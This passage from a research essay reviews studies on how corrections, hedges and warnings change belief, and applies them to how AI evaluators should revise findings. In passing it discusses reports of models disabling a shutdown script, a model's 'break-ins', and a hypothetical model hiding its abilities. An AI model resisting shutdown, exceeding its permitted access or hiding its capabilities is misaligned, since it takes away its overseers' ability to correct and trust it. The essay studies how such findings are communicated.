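Several things could explain why the candidates' ratings suffered more reliably than John's. Each participant in Cohen and colleagues' experiments judged many candidates, some accused and some not, which makes it easier to detect small effects like the gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation after two days. People may also find misconduct by a politician easy to believe. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that retracted claims may persist when they agree with existing beliefs, and cite earlier experiments on mistaken mental health diagnoses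 and on politicians from the opposing party. Finally, a voter who thinks refutations are occasionally wrong has a sensible reason to prefer a candidate who was never accused.

A corrected claim's remaining influence may also depend on whether the claim was negative or positive. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* reports a study in which negative misinformation kept some influence after correction and positive misinformation did not. The corrections reduced both effects by about the same amount, but the negative claims had changed attitudes more to begin with, so more of their effect remained.

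### Explanations of why a model misbehaved

None of these experiments used claims about AI models, so applying them to evaluation findings is an inference. They suggest that a mistaken explanation of a model's behaviour will usually be harder to correct than a mistaken number. For example, "it wanted to survive" explains why a model disabled a shutdown script, how much effort it put into doing so, and what it might do next. If the model-updating account is right, removing that explanation leaves a gap in readers' understanding, whereas they can correct a time horizon that was 20% too long without changing the rest of the story.

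The two responses to the shutdown tests should then have had different effects. Google DeepMind's researchers offered another explanation, that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. Palisade concluded in July 2025 that it could not say for certain why the models had resisted. Palisade's conclusion was more cautious and perhaps more accurate, but it gave readers no explanation to replace a survival drive.

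Anthropic's correction in September 2026 went the other way, from a fairly reassuring explanation to a more worrying one. It supplied a replacement cause, and the study of positive and negative claims gives some reason to expect a reassuring claim to fade more easily. But that study was about a different subject, and people who liked Anthropic's first explanation might have found the second uncomfortable.

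Distrust could also have different effects in the two cases. A reader who thinks AI companies play down their models' faults has reason to discount a correction that makes a model look safer, and may reasonably stay somewhat alarmed. The same reader has less reason to discount Anthropic's September account, which made its models look worse. If researchers later found that people still believed the first version of either story, they would need to find out how much those people trusted the correction before calling the belief an error.

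Existing beliefs probably favour the survival explanation too. Fiction had made machines that refuse to be switched off familiar long before anyone tested o3. Someone who hears only that Palisade's results do not prove a survival drive still needs an explanation for the disabled shutdown script, and already knows one from fiction.

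## How much corrections change belief, and what makes them work

In the influential paper *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2023) concluded that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation "were, on average, not successful". They combined 205 results from 74 reports, with 60,861 participants, and found an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.43.

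The conclusion depended on what they had averaged. The same experiments contain good evidence that corrections reduce belief.

### How the average came out near zero

Chan and Albarracín combined correction effects (how far belief fell) with persistence effects (how much of it remained), whose sign they reversed. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, illustrates the problem with an invented claim that eating ants cures COVID. Suppose three groups rate their belief in it from 0 to 100:

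| Group | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Never saw the claim | 30 |
| Saw the claim but no correction | 70 |
| Saw the claim and then a correction | 50 |

The correction effect is 70 − 50 = 20. The persistence effect is 50 − 30 = 20, or −20 with the sign reversed. The two average to zero, although the correction removed half of what the claim had added. Simmons compares this to a dieter who hoped to lose 10 pounds and lost 5. Averaging the 5 pounds lost with the 5 not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had done nothing.

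If the correction effect is C and the persistence effect is P, the average is (C − P) / 2, which is zero when a correction removes half of the added belief. If the correction had lowered belief only to 58, the average would have been (12 − 28) / 2 = −8, even though belief fell by 12 points.

Chan and Albarracín had made their data public, so Simmons could estimate the two effects separately. By then they had found mistakes in their own coding of the results and were correcting the paper. The combined figure in the corrected version is 0.11 instead of 0.19, and the conclusion is the same. These are the separate estimates from the corrected data:

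| Analysis | Correction effect | Persistence effect, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and Albarracín | 0.39 | −0.34 |
| Simmons | 0.48 | −0.39 |

The estimates differ because Chan and Albarracín's model treats all results as independent, while Simmons's allows for several coming from the same study. Both correction effects are clearly above zero. If belief ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that about 65% of uncorrected people believe the claim more strongly than the average corrected person does. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

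Simmons advised against citing even the separate averages, because the experiments differ so much and some may be flawed. The figures are better evidence that corrections work than of how well a particular correction will work.

### The defence of pooling

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in October 2025 in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had also published the original paper. Chan and Albarracín defended their method in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published alongside it. They wrote that they had aimed to find out when corrections do better or worse, not to estimate an average. Only 28% of the experiments had measured both the correction effect and persistence, while 45% had measured only the correction effect and 27% only persistence, so pooling let them use more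 of the data. They also argued that meta-analysts routinely combine different measures.

Chan and Albarracín argue that the published results suggest some studies are missing. Researchers who study corrections seem to avoid publishing experiments in which corrections fail, while those who study persistence seem to avoid publishing experiments in which little belief persists. The estimates from both sets of studies may therefore be too large. When Chan and Albarracín combined the two sets, the results no longer looked lopsided.

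This is a good reason not to treat 0.39 as exact, but it doesn't justify using the combined figure instead. Most readers want to know whether a correction lowers belief at all, whereas the combined figure shows roughly whether corrections remove more than half of the belief a claim added. Chan and Albarracín also describe a negative combined figure as a backfiring effect, but in the example where belief fell to 58, the figure was negative even though the correction had lowered belief.

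Chan and Albarracín had already told Simmons that "correction" and "debunking" were separate technical terms in their meta-analysis, and that a debunking effect near zero did not mean corrections had no effect. Butler and colleagues examined 52 papers that cited the meta-analysis and judged that 18 used it as evidence that corrections of scientific claims have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín reviewed the same papers and agreed about only six.

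They rejected most of the others because those papers referred to the debunking effect. One of the rejected papers called debunking "relatively ineffective". Few readers would guess that "debunking" had a special meaning there, so 18 is probably the better guide to what readers learned. Albarracín had blurred the terms herself in a 2025 chapter, one of the 52 listed in the reply, where she and a colleague wrote that the effect of the correction "did not achieve statistical significance". An account of the study on the website Giving Compass went further, claiming that people believe misinformation "as much before as after the debunk", which the separate estimates contradict.

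The two sides disagree less about the evidence than their exchange suggests. Two weeks later, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) published a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*. They concluded that debunking generally reduces false beliefs without eliminating them. Briony Swire-Thompson, one of Butler's co-authors, also signed the statement.

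Even the combined result depends on the method of meta-analysis. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced it with the original data and code, but the effect became statistically significant when they used other methods.

### Estimates from other meta-analyses

*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) had earlier found much larger effects among 6,878 participants. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants to measure how much influence misinformation retained after a correction. It reported a correlation of 0.05, or about 0.10 standard deviations if the groups are of equal size.

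| Meta-analysis | Correction effect | Persistence effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chan, Jones and colleagues | 1.14 to 1.33 | 0.75 to 1.06 |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | – | about 0.10 |
| Chan and Albarracín, corrected data | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The "debunking effect" in the 2017 paper is the same quantity as the "correction effect" in the 2023 paper. The 2017 figure of 1.14 to 1.33 should therefore be compared with the 2023 figure of 0.39, which is still much smaller. The 2023 figure of 0.19 measures a different quantity.

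The subject matter may explain part of that drop. People often have opinions about vaccines or climate change before they read about them in a study, but not about a fictional warehouse. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a 2024 review, mentions research suggesting that corrections may be 60% less effective against real misinformation than against claims that researchers invented.

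AI evaluation findings fall somewhere in between. Hardly anyone had a view on Codex-mini before Palisade tested it, but many people had views on whether AI is dangerous. An evaluator can reasonably expect a correction to reduce but not eliminate belief in the original finding among people who read the correction. The evaluator cannot predict the amounts from these meta-analyses, because none of them covers AI evaluation findings and their estimates of persistence range from 0.10 to about 1.

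### Supplying another explanation

A false claim persists less when the correction supplies another cause, as the model-updating account predicts. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* repeats the advice that the new explanation should account for as much as the old one and be about as complex.

This advice is easier to follow in some cases than others. "It was confused about which instruction came first" is nearly as short as "it wanted to survive", and it explains the same edited script. Anthropic's September account of the break-ins varied by model. It may have been more accurate than "Claude believed it was in a simulation", but it was harder to remember.

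Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, tested whether a correction works better when it explains how the false claim came about. Their corrections blamed either deliberate deception or an honest error. In two experiments, they found no evidence that either explanation worked better than only identifying the claim as false.

So Anthropic's explanation that it had rushed to disclose the break-ins probably did little to change what readers believed about the models. Its new account of why Mythos 5 acted as it did was more likely to change those beliefs. An organisation may still have good reasons to explain its mistakes, since readers may want to know whether it will repeat them.

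### Repeating the claim in order to correct it

For years, psychologists worried that a correction could strengthen a false claim by repeating it. People tend to believe familiar statements more, so a reader might forget the correction but still recognize the claim. Researchers call this the familiarity backfire effect. They commonly advised educators, journalists and science communicators to mention the false claim as little as possible.

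The evidence behind this advice was thin. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration came from an unpublished manuscript. In that study, participants read a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, they misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts, and their attitudes to the vaccine were more negative than those of a comparison group.

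Later experiments mostly point the other way. In the eye-movement study reported in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, 74 students at an Australian university read 12 pairs of short news articles. The first article in each pair gave a cause for an event, for example that somebody had lit a bushfire deliberately. The second article did one of three things:

- It added other details and left the cause alone.
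- It reported that lightning had started the fire, without mentioning arson.
- It recalled the earlier report of arson, stated that the authorities had ruled this out, and then gave lightning as the cause.

The students then answered questions about what had happened and rated statements such as whether the government should spend more on preventing arson. All scores run from 0 to 1:

| | No correction | Correction without reminder | Correction with reminder |
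|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the original cause | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Recall of the original cause | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Recall of the new cause | – | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Recall that the cause had changed | – | 0.32 | 0.53 |

The reminder helped people remember the original cause, yet they relied on it less. If familiarity were enough to produce belief, remembering the cause better should have made them rely on it more. The researchers think a reminder helps readers notice that the two explanations conflict and replace the first with the second. Students also read the second article slightly faster when it contained the reminder, even after adjustment for its length, which may mean they found it easier to follow.

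The reminder's benefit was modest and only just statistically significant. Most of the fall in reliance came from the correction and the new cause. The students answered questions after every four stories, so they may have learned to watch for changes of cause. Every group had read the original cause, so it is unclear from the score of 0.49 how much influence was left.

A much larger body of research on teaching supports the same approach. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants. A refutation text states a common misconception, tells the reader that it is wrong, and gives the correct account. People who read refutation texts held more accurate beliefs afterwards, by 0.37 standard deviations, than people who read texts on the same content that did not refute the misconception.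 This advantage did not depend clearly on any of the 26 characteristics of texts, readers and studies examined. There was no clear effect on attitudes, but only seven studies measured them.

A results page that replaces an old number without mentioning it is like a text that gives only the correct facts. If the research on teaching carries over, people who remember the old number will learn less from that page than from one that also repeats the old number and marks it as wrong.

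A correction may introduce a claim to people who had never heard it. The warehouse experiment in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* is somewhat reassuring, because readers who saw only the correction relied on the claim about paint and gas much less than readers who saw only the claim. However, the experiment could not rule out that the correction slightly increased belief in the claim.

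The fear has therefore proved mostly unfounded. Someone correcting a finding that is already in the news has little reason to avoid naming it. If a mistaken result has reached only a few specialists, announcing the correction to everyone is less useful, because most of the audience has nothing to unlearn.

### Detail and format

More detailed corrections probably work better, but Chan, Jones and colleagues found that they were associated with both larger correction effects and greater persistence of the misinformation. A 2017 press release about the study from the Annenberg Public Policy Center emphasised that a detailed message changes more minds than a label that merely calls the claim wrong. The 2024 review mentioned only the link between detail and persistence.

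Detailed corrections can have both a larger correction effect and a larger persistence effect without the detail doing any harm. Suppose one claim raises belief by 40 points, and a detailed correction removes 25 of them and leaves 15. Another claim raises belief by 20 points, and a brief correction removes 12 and leaves 8. The detailed correction removes more points and leaves more behind, but each correction removes about 60% of the added belief. This pattern could appear because researchers wrote more detailed corrections for more persuasive claims.

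The consensus statement concludes that corrections work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong. Chan also recommended detailed corrections after the 2023 meta-analysis, in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Research identifies factors that make correcting misinformation about science more successful*. But adding detail to a reply on social media seems to achieve little. In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021), an experiment with 2,228 participants, researchers replied to people who had indicated they would share a false story. The replies were direct or hedged, with a simple or a detailed explanation. Neither hedging nor detail had much effect on whether people answered or accepted the correction.

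Short replies may have little effect whatever their wording. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* reports an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the UK. In India and Brazil, brief corrections from other users slightly reduced belief in misinformation, often by too little to be statistically significant. The effects in the UK were even smaller. A one-sentence correction posted by an evaluator under a viral thread will therefore probably do little, though a reply from the thread's own author may be more persuasive than one from a stranger.

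Presentation seems to matter less than content. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared formats in four experiments and found only small differences. *You don't have to tell a story!* (Ecker, Butler and Hamby, 2020) found no need to present corrections as narratives. According to the consensus statement, corrections worked equally well whether their tone was rude, neutral or affirming.

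### Who makes the correction

Readers appear to care more about a corrector's honesty than about the corrector's expertise. In experiments by the psychologists Guillory and Geraci, people read that a politician had taken a bribe and then read a retraction. The retraction worked better when it came from a trustworthy source, but the source's expertise made no difference. However, the "expert" sources included the politician himself, who knew what had happened but had an obvious reason to lie.

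Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, separated the two qualities more carefully. Their 53 students read several news stories, including one in which fish died in a river and people suspected pollution from a nearby mine. A named person then denied that the mine was responsible. Ecker and Antonio chose sources that people in a pilot study had rated as more or less expert and more or less trustworthy. They scored how far the students still relied on the original claim, from 0 to 10. Without any retraction, the average was 5.31. With one, the averages were:

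| | Less trustworthy source | More trustworthy source |
|---|---|---|
| Less expert source | 5.04 | 4.37 |
| More expert source | 5.19 | 4.33 |

Only retractions from trustworthy sources made a clear difference. But in a second experiment, with 68 students, neither kind of retraction reduced reliance on the claim. Reliance averaged 4.93 among students who saw the claim without a retraction, 5.24 after a retraction from a trustworthy source, and 5.88 after one from a less trustworthy source. Students who never saw the claim averaged 3.13.

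Ecker and Antonio suspect that asking the students to rate the credibility of every message made them unusually sceptical, though they call this speculative. The retractions in both experiments also denied the claim without giving evidence or context. In comparable studies, retractions had roughly halved people's reliance on the claim.

Distrust did not explain everything either. In the second experiment, 23 students gave the trustworthy source's retraction the highest possible credibility rating, yet they still scored 4.83. The group is small, but the result suggests that people can accept a correction and keep using the claim it corrected.

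Other evidence on how the source of a correction affects belief is mixed. Hey and colleagues found that corrections were more effective when readers knew in advance that the corrector had a record of accurate work. According to Ecker and Antonio, Walter and Tukachinsky found no significant effect of the corrector's credibility across studies. Walter and Tukachinsky did find that corrections work better when they come from the source of the original claim.

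That favours evaluators who correct their own findings, as METR and Anthropic did. But Walter and Tukachinsky also found that claims from credible sources are harder to correct. People may therefore be most likely to keep believing a respected evaluator's mistakes, even though that evaluator may be the best placed to correct them.

Readers may take a correction from outside for one side of an argument. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* reports an experiment in which corrections were more effective when labeled "fact-check" than when presented as scientific disagreement. Google DeepMind's re-analysis of the shutdown tests could easily have looked like a disagreement, and to some extent it was one. Calling it a fact-check might have persuaded more people, but would have overstated how much the re-analysis settled.

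### Timing, repetition and existing beliefs

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when time had passed since the original claim, and when people had encountered the claim several times before the correction. These comparisons are between studies that may have differed in other ways. The experiment with coloured balls gives some independent support, since people handled a retraction better when it withdrew the latest piece of evidence.

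In laboratory studies, the correction follows the claim much sooner than the days or weeks that METR and Anthropic took. Ecker and Antonio's students read the retraction a few sentences after the claim, and the students in the eye-movement study read it in the next article. A claim that stays uncorrected for weeks also has more time to spread, so a longer delay usually means more repetition. In Memon and colleagues' model, a later retraction reaches more of the people who believe the claim, but by then those people may be harder to persuade.

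Corrections also work better when they fit what people already believe. For science corrections, Chan advised keeping the subject out of politics where possible, and otherwise writing the correction to suit the reader's politics. An evaluator could hardly follow the second piece of advice, because supporters and critics of AI companies will read the same notice.

It is unclear whether alarming claims are harder to correct than reassuring ones. The study of COVID misinformation gave some reason to expect reassuring claims to fade more easily. But Giving Compass reports that Chan and Albarracín found the opposite for scientific claims, where misinformation that makes people feel good about themselves or the future was harder to correct. The evidence is mixed and none of it is about AI, so Anthropic had no good reason to assume that its first account would be easy to replace.

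## What warnings, labels and hedges do at first release

Evaluators can also prepare readers for a possible correction when they first release a finding, by calling it preliminary, writing "may" instead of "does", or warning that it could change. These steps may affect how much readers trust the evaluator, but that is separate from whether the claim becomes easier to correct.

A hedge could help simply because people believe the claim less to begin with, or it could make the correction itself more effective. The invented laboratory that withdrew its suspicious transcripts shows the difference. Its reader's belief that the model was hiding its abilities went from 0.20 to 0.67, then fell to 0.34 after a retraction that seemed 70% likely to be sound. Suppose the laboratory had said from the start that there was an even chance the transcripts came from a logging fault:

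- Probability after the hedged release: 0.50 × 0.667 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.43
- Probability after the retraction: 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.43 = 0.27

The reader now ends 7 percentage points above the starting point instead of 14, because the hedge reduced how much belief the reader added at first. It didn't make the retraction more effective, since the retraction removed 70% of the added belief in both cases. If the transcripts had been genuine, the same hedge would have left the reader too sceptical until somebody confirmed them.

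The retraction would work better if the hedge made it more believable. A reader who already knows that a logging fault is likely may readily accept that one occurred. If the reader's confidence in the retraction rose from 70% to 90%, the final probability would be 0.22, close to its starting value.

### Warning readers in advance

The best evidence that a warning can strengthen a correction comes from Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*. They gave 125 psychology students a story about a minibus accident, told in 14 messages. The fourth message described the passengers as elderly people returning to a nursing home. In most versions, the eleventh message reported that the passengers were not elderly, and one version added that they were college hockey players returning from a victory party.

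Two groups of students read a warning before the story. One group read a general warning that the media sometimes publish without checking the facts, so it was important to read carefully. The other read a specific warning that people keep relying on information after its retraction, with the examples of Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction and of jurors who use inadmissible evidence. Students in this second group were also asked not to rely on outdated information.

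After 15 minutes of unrelated work, the students answered questions such as why it had been hard to get the passengers out of the bus. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang counted the answers that relied on the passengers' being old, up to a maximum of 20:

| Group | Average number of references to elderly passengers |
|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.06 |
| Retraction only | 4.04 |
| General warning, then retraction | 3.36 |
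| Specific warning, then retraction | 2.12 |
| Retraction that mentioned the hockey players | 2.22 |

Each group had only 25 students, and neither the benefit of the plain retraction nor the extra benefit of the general warning was statistically significant, but the general warning did help the students who remembered the retraction. The specific warning worked about as well as telling students who the passengers really were, and it didn't make them write less or remember fewer facts.

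In a second experiment, 42 students got the specific warning and were later told that the passengers were hockey players. Their average fell to 1.04, but 17 of them still referred to elderly passengers at least once. Students whose story had hockey players from the start never did, so these references came from the retracted message.

The second experiment also included 25 students who read the specific warning and then a story with no retraction. They averaged 4.64 references, not far below the 5.06 of the unwarned students in the first experiment. Comparing groups across experiments is risky, but the warning seems to have mostly made the retraction more effective and done little to make students doubt a claim that nobody had withdrawn. An evaluator would want a warning to work this way, because hedges do most of their harm to findings that turn out to be right.

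Unfortunately, "these results are preliminary" is much more like the general warning than the specific one. The specific warning included a description of a mental habit and an instruction to resist it, and some of its effect may have come from students following that instruction. They also had to follow it for less than an hour, whereas someone who read Anthropic's first account of the break-ins in July would have had to remember such a warning until September.

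### Inoculation

Psychologists have tried to strengthen warnings by adding practice. In this method, called inoculation, they warn people that someone may mislead them, show them a weak example of a misleading message, and refute it.

Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccination against misinformation*, tested this on 137 people, mostly students. Half of them first read a version of the specific warning, then a story about a food ingredient that seemed harmful until several research teams found it safe. They then rated how strongly they believed the ingredient should be banned, received feedback on how badly the story had misled them, and read about how misinformation works.

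Everyone then read six short stories, three of which contained a claim and a retraction. The source of the retraction varied. In a story about a footballer accused of doping, it could be the director of an anti-doping committee, who was informed and trustworthy; a popular sports commentator, who was trustworthy but had no inside information; or the footballer's manager, who knew the facts but had a reason to lie.

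Without inoculation, retractions somewhat reduced people's reliance on the claim, and who issued them made no clear difference. Inoculated people relied on the claim much less after a retraction from somebody like the committee director, and their answers no longer differed clearly from those about stories that had never contained such a claim. Inoculation helped only slightly when the commentator issued the retraction and had no clear effect when the manager did. Among inoculated people, the manager's retraction was no longer clearly better than none.

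So inoculation seems to make people look more closely at who is correcting the claim. A developer that withdraws an alarming finding about its own model is in much the same position as the manager, because it knows the most and has the most to gain from the correction. If the result carries over to AI, a strong warning at first release would help a correction from an independent institute more than one from the developer.

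Part of the effect was probably general caution, because inoculated people gave fewer answers that fit the claim even when the story had never made it. Evaluators also can't give readers a training exercise before they open a blog post.

An advance warning doesn't replace a good correction either. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* compared refuting a claim before people saw it with refuting it afterwards. Both reduced reliance on the claim, but refuting it afterwards generally worked better. People also relied more on explicit claims than on implied ones, which gives evaluators a weak reason to describe what a model did without stating a motive. Earlier research had found that people relied more on implied claims, but Buczel and colleagues mention that later experiments failed to repeat that result.

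How long inoculation lasts is also uncertain. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* cites earlier work in which protection had not clearly weakened after a week, and researchers who think it may start to weaken after two. Such protection might last until a correction as quick as METR's, but not until one as slow as Anthropic's.

### Hedges and the "preprint" label

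Hedges and labels are far more common than formal warnings, and researchers had a good chance to study them during the pandemic. Journalists were reporting on preprints, papers that scientists post online before other experts have reviewed them. Critics urged journalists to make clear that these papers had not been reviewed.

In April 2021, Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues showed 415 American adults one of four versions of a news article about a real preprint (*Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain*, 2023). The preprint suggested that the COVID-19 vaccine protects people whether or not they get side effects such as chills. Two versions of the article used words such as "may" and "could" and quoted the scientists admitting that they did not know why people react differently. The other two used words such as "shows" and "will". One version in each pair also called the study a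 preprint and briefly explained the term.

Readers of the hedged versions thought the evidence was less certain. The preprint label had no effect on this or any other outcome measured. When Ratcliff and colleagues asked participants what "preprint" means, only 25% gave an acceptable answer, even though any mention of preliminary evidence counted. Many thought it meant a draft awaiting final edits. People who had just read an explanation of the term did no better than the rest.

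"Preliminary" is easier to understand than "preprint", but the article's explanation was also in plain English and had no effect. Readers may need to understand a check before its absence worries them. Ratcliff and colleagues cite a study in which people found preprints less credible after a fuller explanation of peer review and a statement that the research had not been through it. Few readers of AI news know what checks an evaluation normally gets, so "we have not yet run a control condition" would probably mean little to them without a sentence explaining what a control condition is for.

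Readers also had some reason to ignore the preprint label. According to research that Ratcliff and colleagues cite, findings about COVID-19 seldom changed substantially between preprint and publication, although many preprints never reached a journal. If an evaluator labels every finding "preliminary" and most of them hold up, readers have little reason to give the label much weight.

The hedges also made some readers less favourable towards the vaccine and less willing to get it, which may not have been intended. The hedges concerned the link between side effects and protection, not whether the vaccine worked, and every version of the article quoted a researcher's assurance that having no side effects was no reason to worry. The effect was small. Attitudes worsened among the 47% of the sample who were least inclined to see medical knowledge as something that changes, but improved among the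 9% who were most inclined to see it that way.

Similarly, a hedge about why an AI model disabled its shutdown script might make some readers doubt that it disabled the script at all. But the vaccine findings may have depended heavily on the topic, since people were unusually wary of uncertainty about COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. Ratcliff and colleagues found mixed results even among other pandemic studies.

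### Whether the doubt lasts

Ratcliff and colleagues questioned people right after they read the article. A hedge that works then may no longer work when a correction appears.

Stanley, Yang and Marsh (2019), in *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely*, had people study statements with qualifiers attached, such as "certain", "improbable" or "impossible". Two days later, participants rated these statements as more likely to be true than new ones, even when every qualifier had expressed doubt. Further studies suggested that this did not depend on whether people remembered the qualifiers. Stanley and colleagues think the old statements had become easier to read and that people took this ease as a sign of truth.

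That is discouraging for anyone who relies on "may" to convey doubt. But people studying a list of separate statements have little reason to think about why one of them is improbable. A reader who knows that an explanation rests on a single test run has a specific reason for doubt to remember, and might be able to work out the doubt again from the facts.

In the sleeper effect, a message gains influence over time because people forget their reason for doubting it or no longer connect that reason with the message. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues distinguish this from a relative sleeper effect, in which the message does not gain influence but the gap in influence between a trusted and a distrusted version closes. Suppose people rate their belief in a firm claim at 60 out of 100 and in a hedged version at 40. If both ratings are 40 a month later, the hedge no longer makes a difference, but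 nobody has become more convinced. If the rating for the hedged version has risen to 50, some people have grown more confident without new evidence.

*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that warning labels on false news helped only briefly. Someone who sees an article tagged "disputed" may later get the same article from a friend without the tag, and believe it.

Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues ran five experiments in China with headlines such as "Shocking! Smoking may bring lower back pain", reported in *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters* (2025). At first, people believed headlines that began with "Shocking!" or a similar word less than the same headlines without it. When they rated the headlines again, after 54 days in the first experiment and two weeks in the second, they believed the sensational ones more than they had at first. Petrova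 (2025) describes the experiments in detail in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*.

In the first experiment, Zhou's team removed the sensational words before the second rating, so belief may have risen because the headline was plainer. In a later experiment, they reminded some participants of the original wording, and belief still rose. The plainer headline therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the result also fits poorly with the idea that people had just forgotten why they were sceptical. If hedges work the same way, repeating the original caveat a few weeks later might not restore the doubt.

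"Shocking!" is a poor substitute for a scientific caveat, though, because it makes a headline look like bad journalism without giving any reason to think the claim is false. The researchers used only true headlines to avoid planting false beliefs, so readers who came to believe them ended up better informed.

Putting the caveat before the claim may help it last. In the waterworks experiment, Hey and colleagues found that a reporter's record affected people's final judgements only if they learned of it before reading the reporter's statement. The researchers waited 45 minutes before asking for those judgements, because information that arrives late can affect an immediate answer and then fade. Older research on persuasion also found that describing a source works better before its message than after. But "Shocking!" also came before the claim, and its effect faded within two weeks. The case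 for putting a caveat first is therefore good when readers will form a view the same day, but much weaker when they won't see the correction until a month later.

### How close anyone has come to a direct test

To test whether hedging a claim makes a later correction more effective, an experimenter would give some people a firm claim and others a hedged one, correct it for half of each group, and compare them all with people who never saw the claim. The uncorrected halves are needed to tell whether the hedge helped the correction work or only lowered belief from the start.

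No published experiment seems to have varied the hedge on a claim made in words and then corrected the claim. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang varied the warning but attributed the claim to the police without a hedge. Ratcliff and colleagues varied the hedge but never corrected the finding. *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* hedged the correction instead of the claim.

The closest evidence on hedging at first release comes from experiments with coloured balls, where participants know from the start that what they see may be uninformative. Few real announcements come with such a clear hedge, yet participants in the version that Gonçalves and colleagues ran still responded too little to retractions. This held even when participants gave an estimate only at the end of each round, so they were not just defending an earlier estimate. It also held among those who seemed to understand the task best.

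People can know that evidence may be worthless and still fail to discard it properly when it turns out to be. But nobody in the experiment saw a draw presented as certain and then withdrawn, so the hedge may have helped compared with no hedge.

Wittrock and colleagues also tested what happens when uncertain evidence turns out to be good. Each ball had a 40% chance of being informative, and participants learned whether it was only after seeing it. When they learned that it was informative, they did not raise their estimates enough, and they responded less than people who had learned this when they saw the ball. If readers treat evaluation findings this way, a finding that an evaluator hedges in March and confirms in June will convince them less than one that the evaluator fully checks before first announcing it in June.

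The effect that evidence still had on people after it was retracted depended on whether they had first reacted to it too strongly or too weakly. A hedge that prevents overreaction might therefore reduce this remaining effect, while one that makes people dismiss a finding might lead them to overcorrect after a retraction. This is speculative, because Wittrock and colleagues observed these reactions rather than producing them by changing how certain the evidence sounded.

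None of these experiments used findings about AI models, but the shutdown tests would be good material for one that did. An experimenter could tell some readers that a model disabled the shutdown script in order to survive, and tell others that survival was one possible reason. Half of each group would then read Google DeepMind's re-analysis. A month later, the experimenter could ask everyone what they think the model would do if someone tried to switch it off after it had finished its work.

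## What a revised finding costs its source in trust

A reader can accept a correction completely and still think less of whoever made the mistake. People who have stopped trusting an evaluator may ignore its next warning, even a sound one. They may also give less weight to the correction itself, as one of Ecker and Antonio's experiments suggested.

Scientists often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. It could do so when a finding first appears, but if the finding later changes, having admitted uncertainty might make them look honest. Most experiments end before the finding changes, so they can detect the initial harm to scientists' reputations but not any later benefit.

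### Trust when a finding first appears

People may doubt a number without doubting whoever produced it, so van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, measured the two separately. In four online experiments, 4,249 people read short texts about subjects such as UK unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some saw a single figure. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be higher or lower. These are the pooled effects, in standard deviations, compared with the figure alone:

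| Uncertainty expressed as | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A statement that the figure could be higher or lower | −0.55 | −0.21 |

It is reasonable to trust a number slightly less after learning that it is imprecise. Van der Bles and colleagues found that giving the uncertainty as a range had almost no effect on trust in the source, while stating it vaguely reduced that trust slightly. They suggest that a range looks more precise, so people are less likely to take it as a sign of incompetence.

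Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it also failed to make people think the number was uncertain. When the researchers halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people's ratings of how uncertain it was did not clearly change. If the same is true of METR's time horizons, a newspaper reader may see an estimate with an interval of 2 to 20 hours as little more uncertain than one with an interval of 4 to 6 hours, unless somebody explains what the width means.

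The team also ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. One version gave the rate as 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers of that version noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. They already trusted the statisticians a good deal, which may partly explain the result.

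In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in 12 countries early in the pandemic. Their 10,519 participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% made no clear difference to trust in the source. The vague statement lowered trust by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, an effect too small to detect without so many participants. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, neither wording affected trust in the source, whether the figure was for current deaths or predicted future ones.

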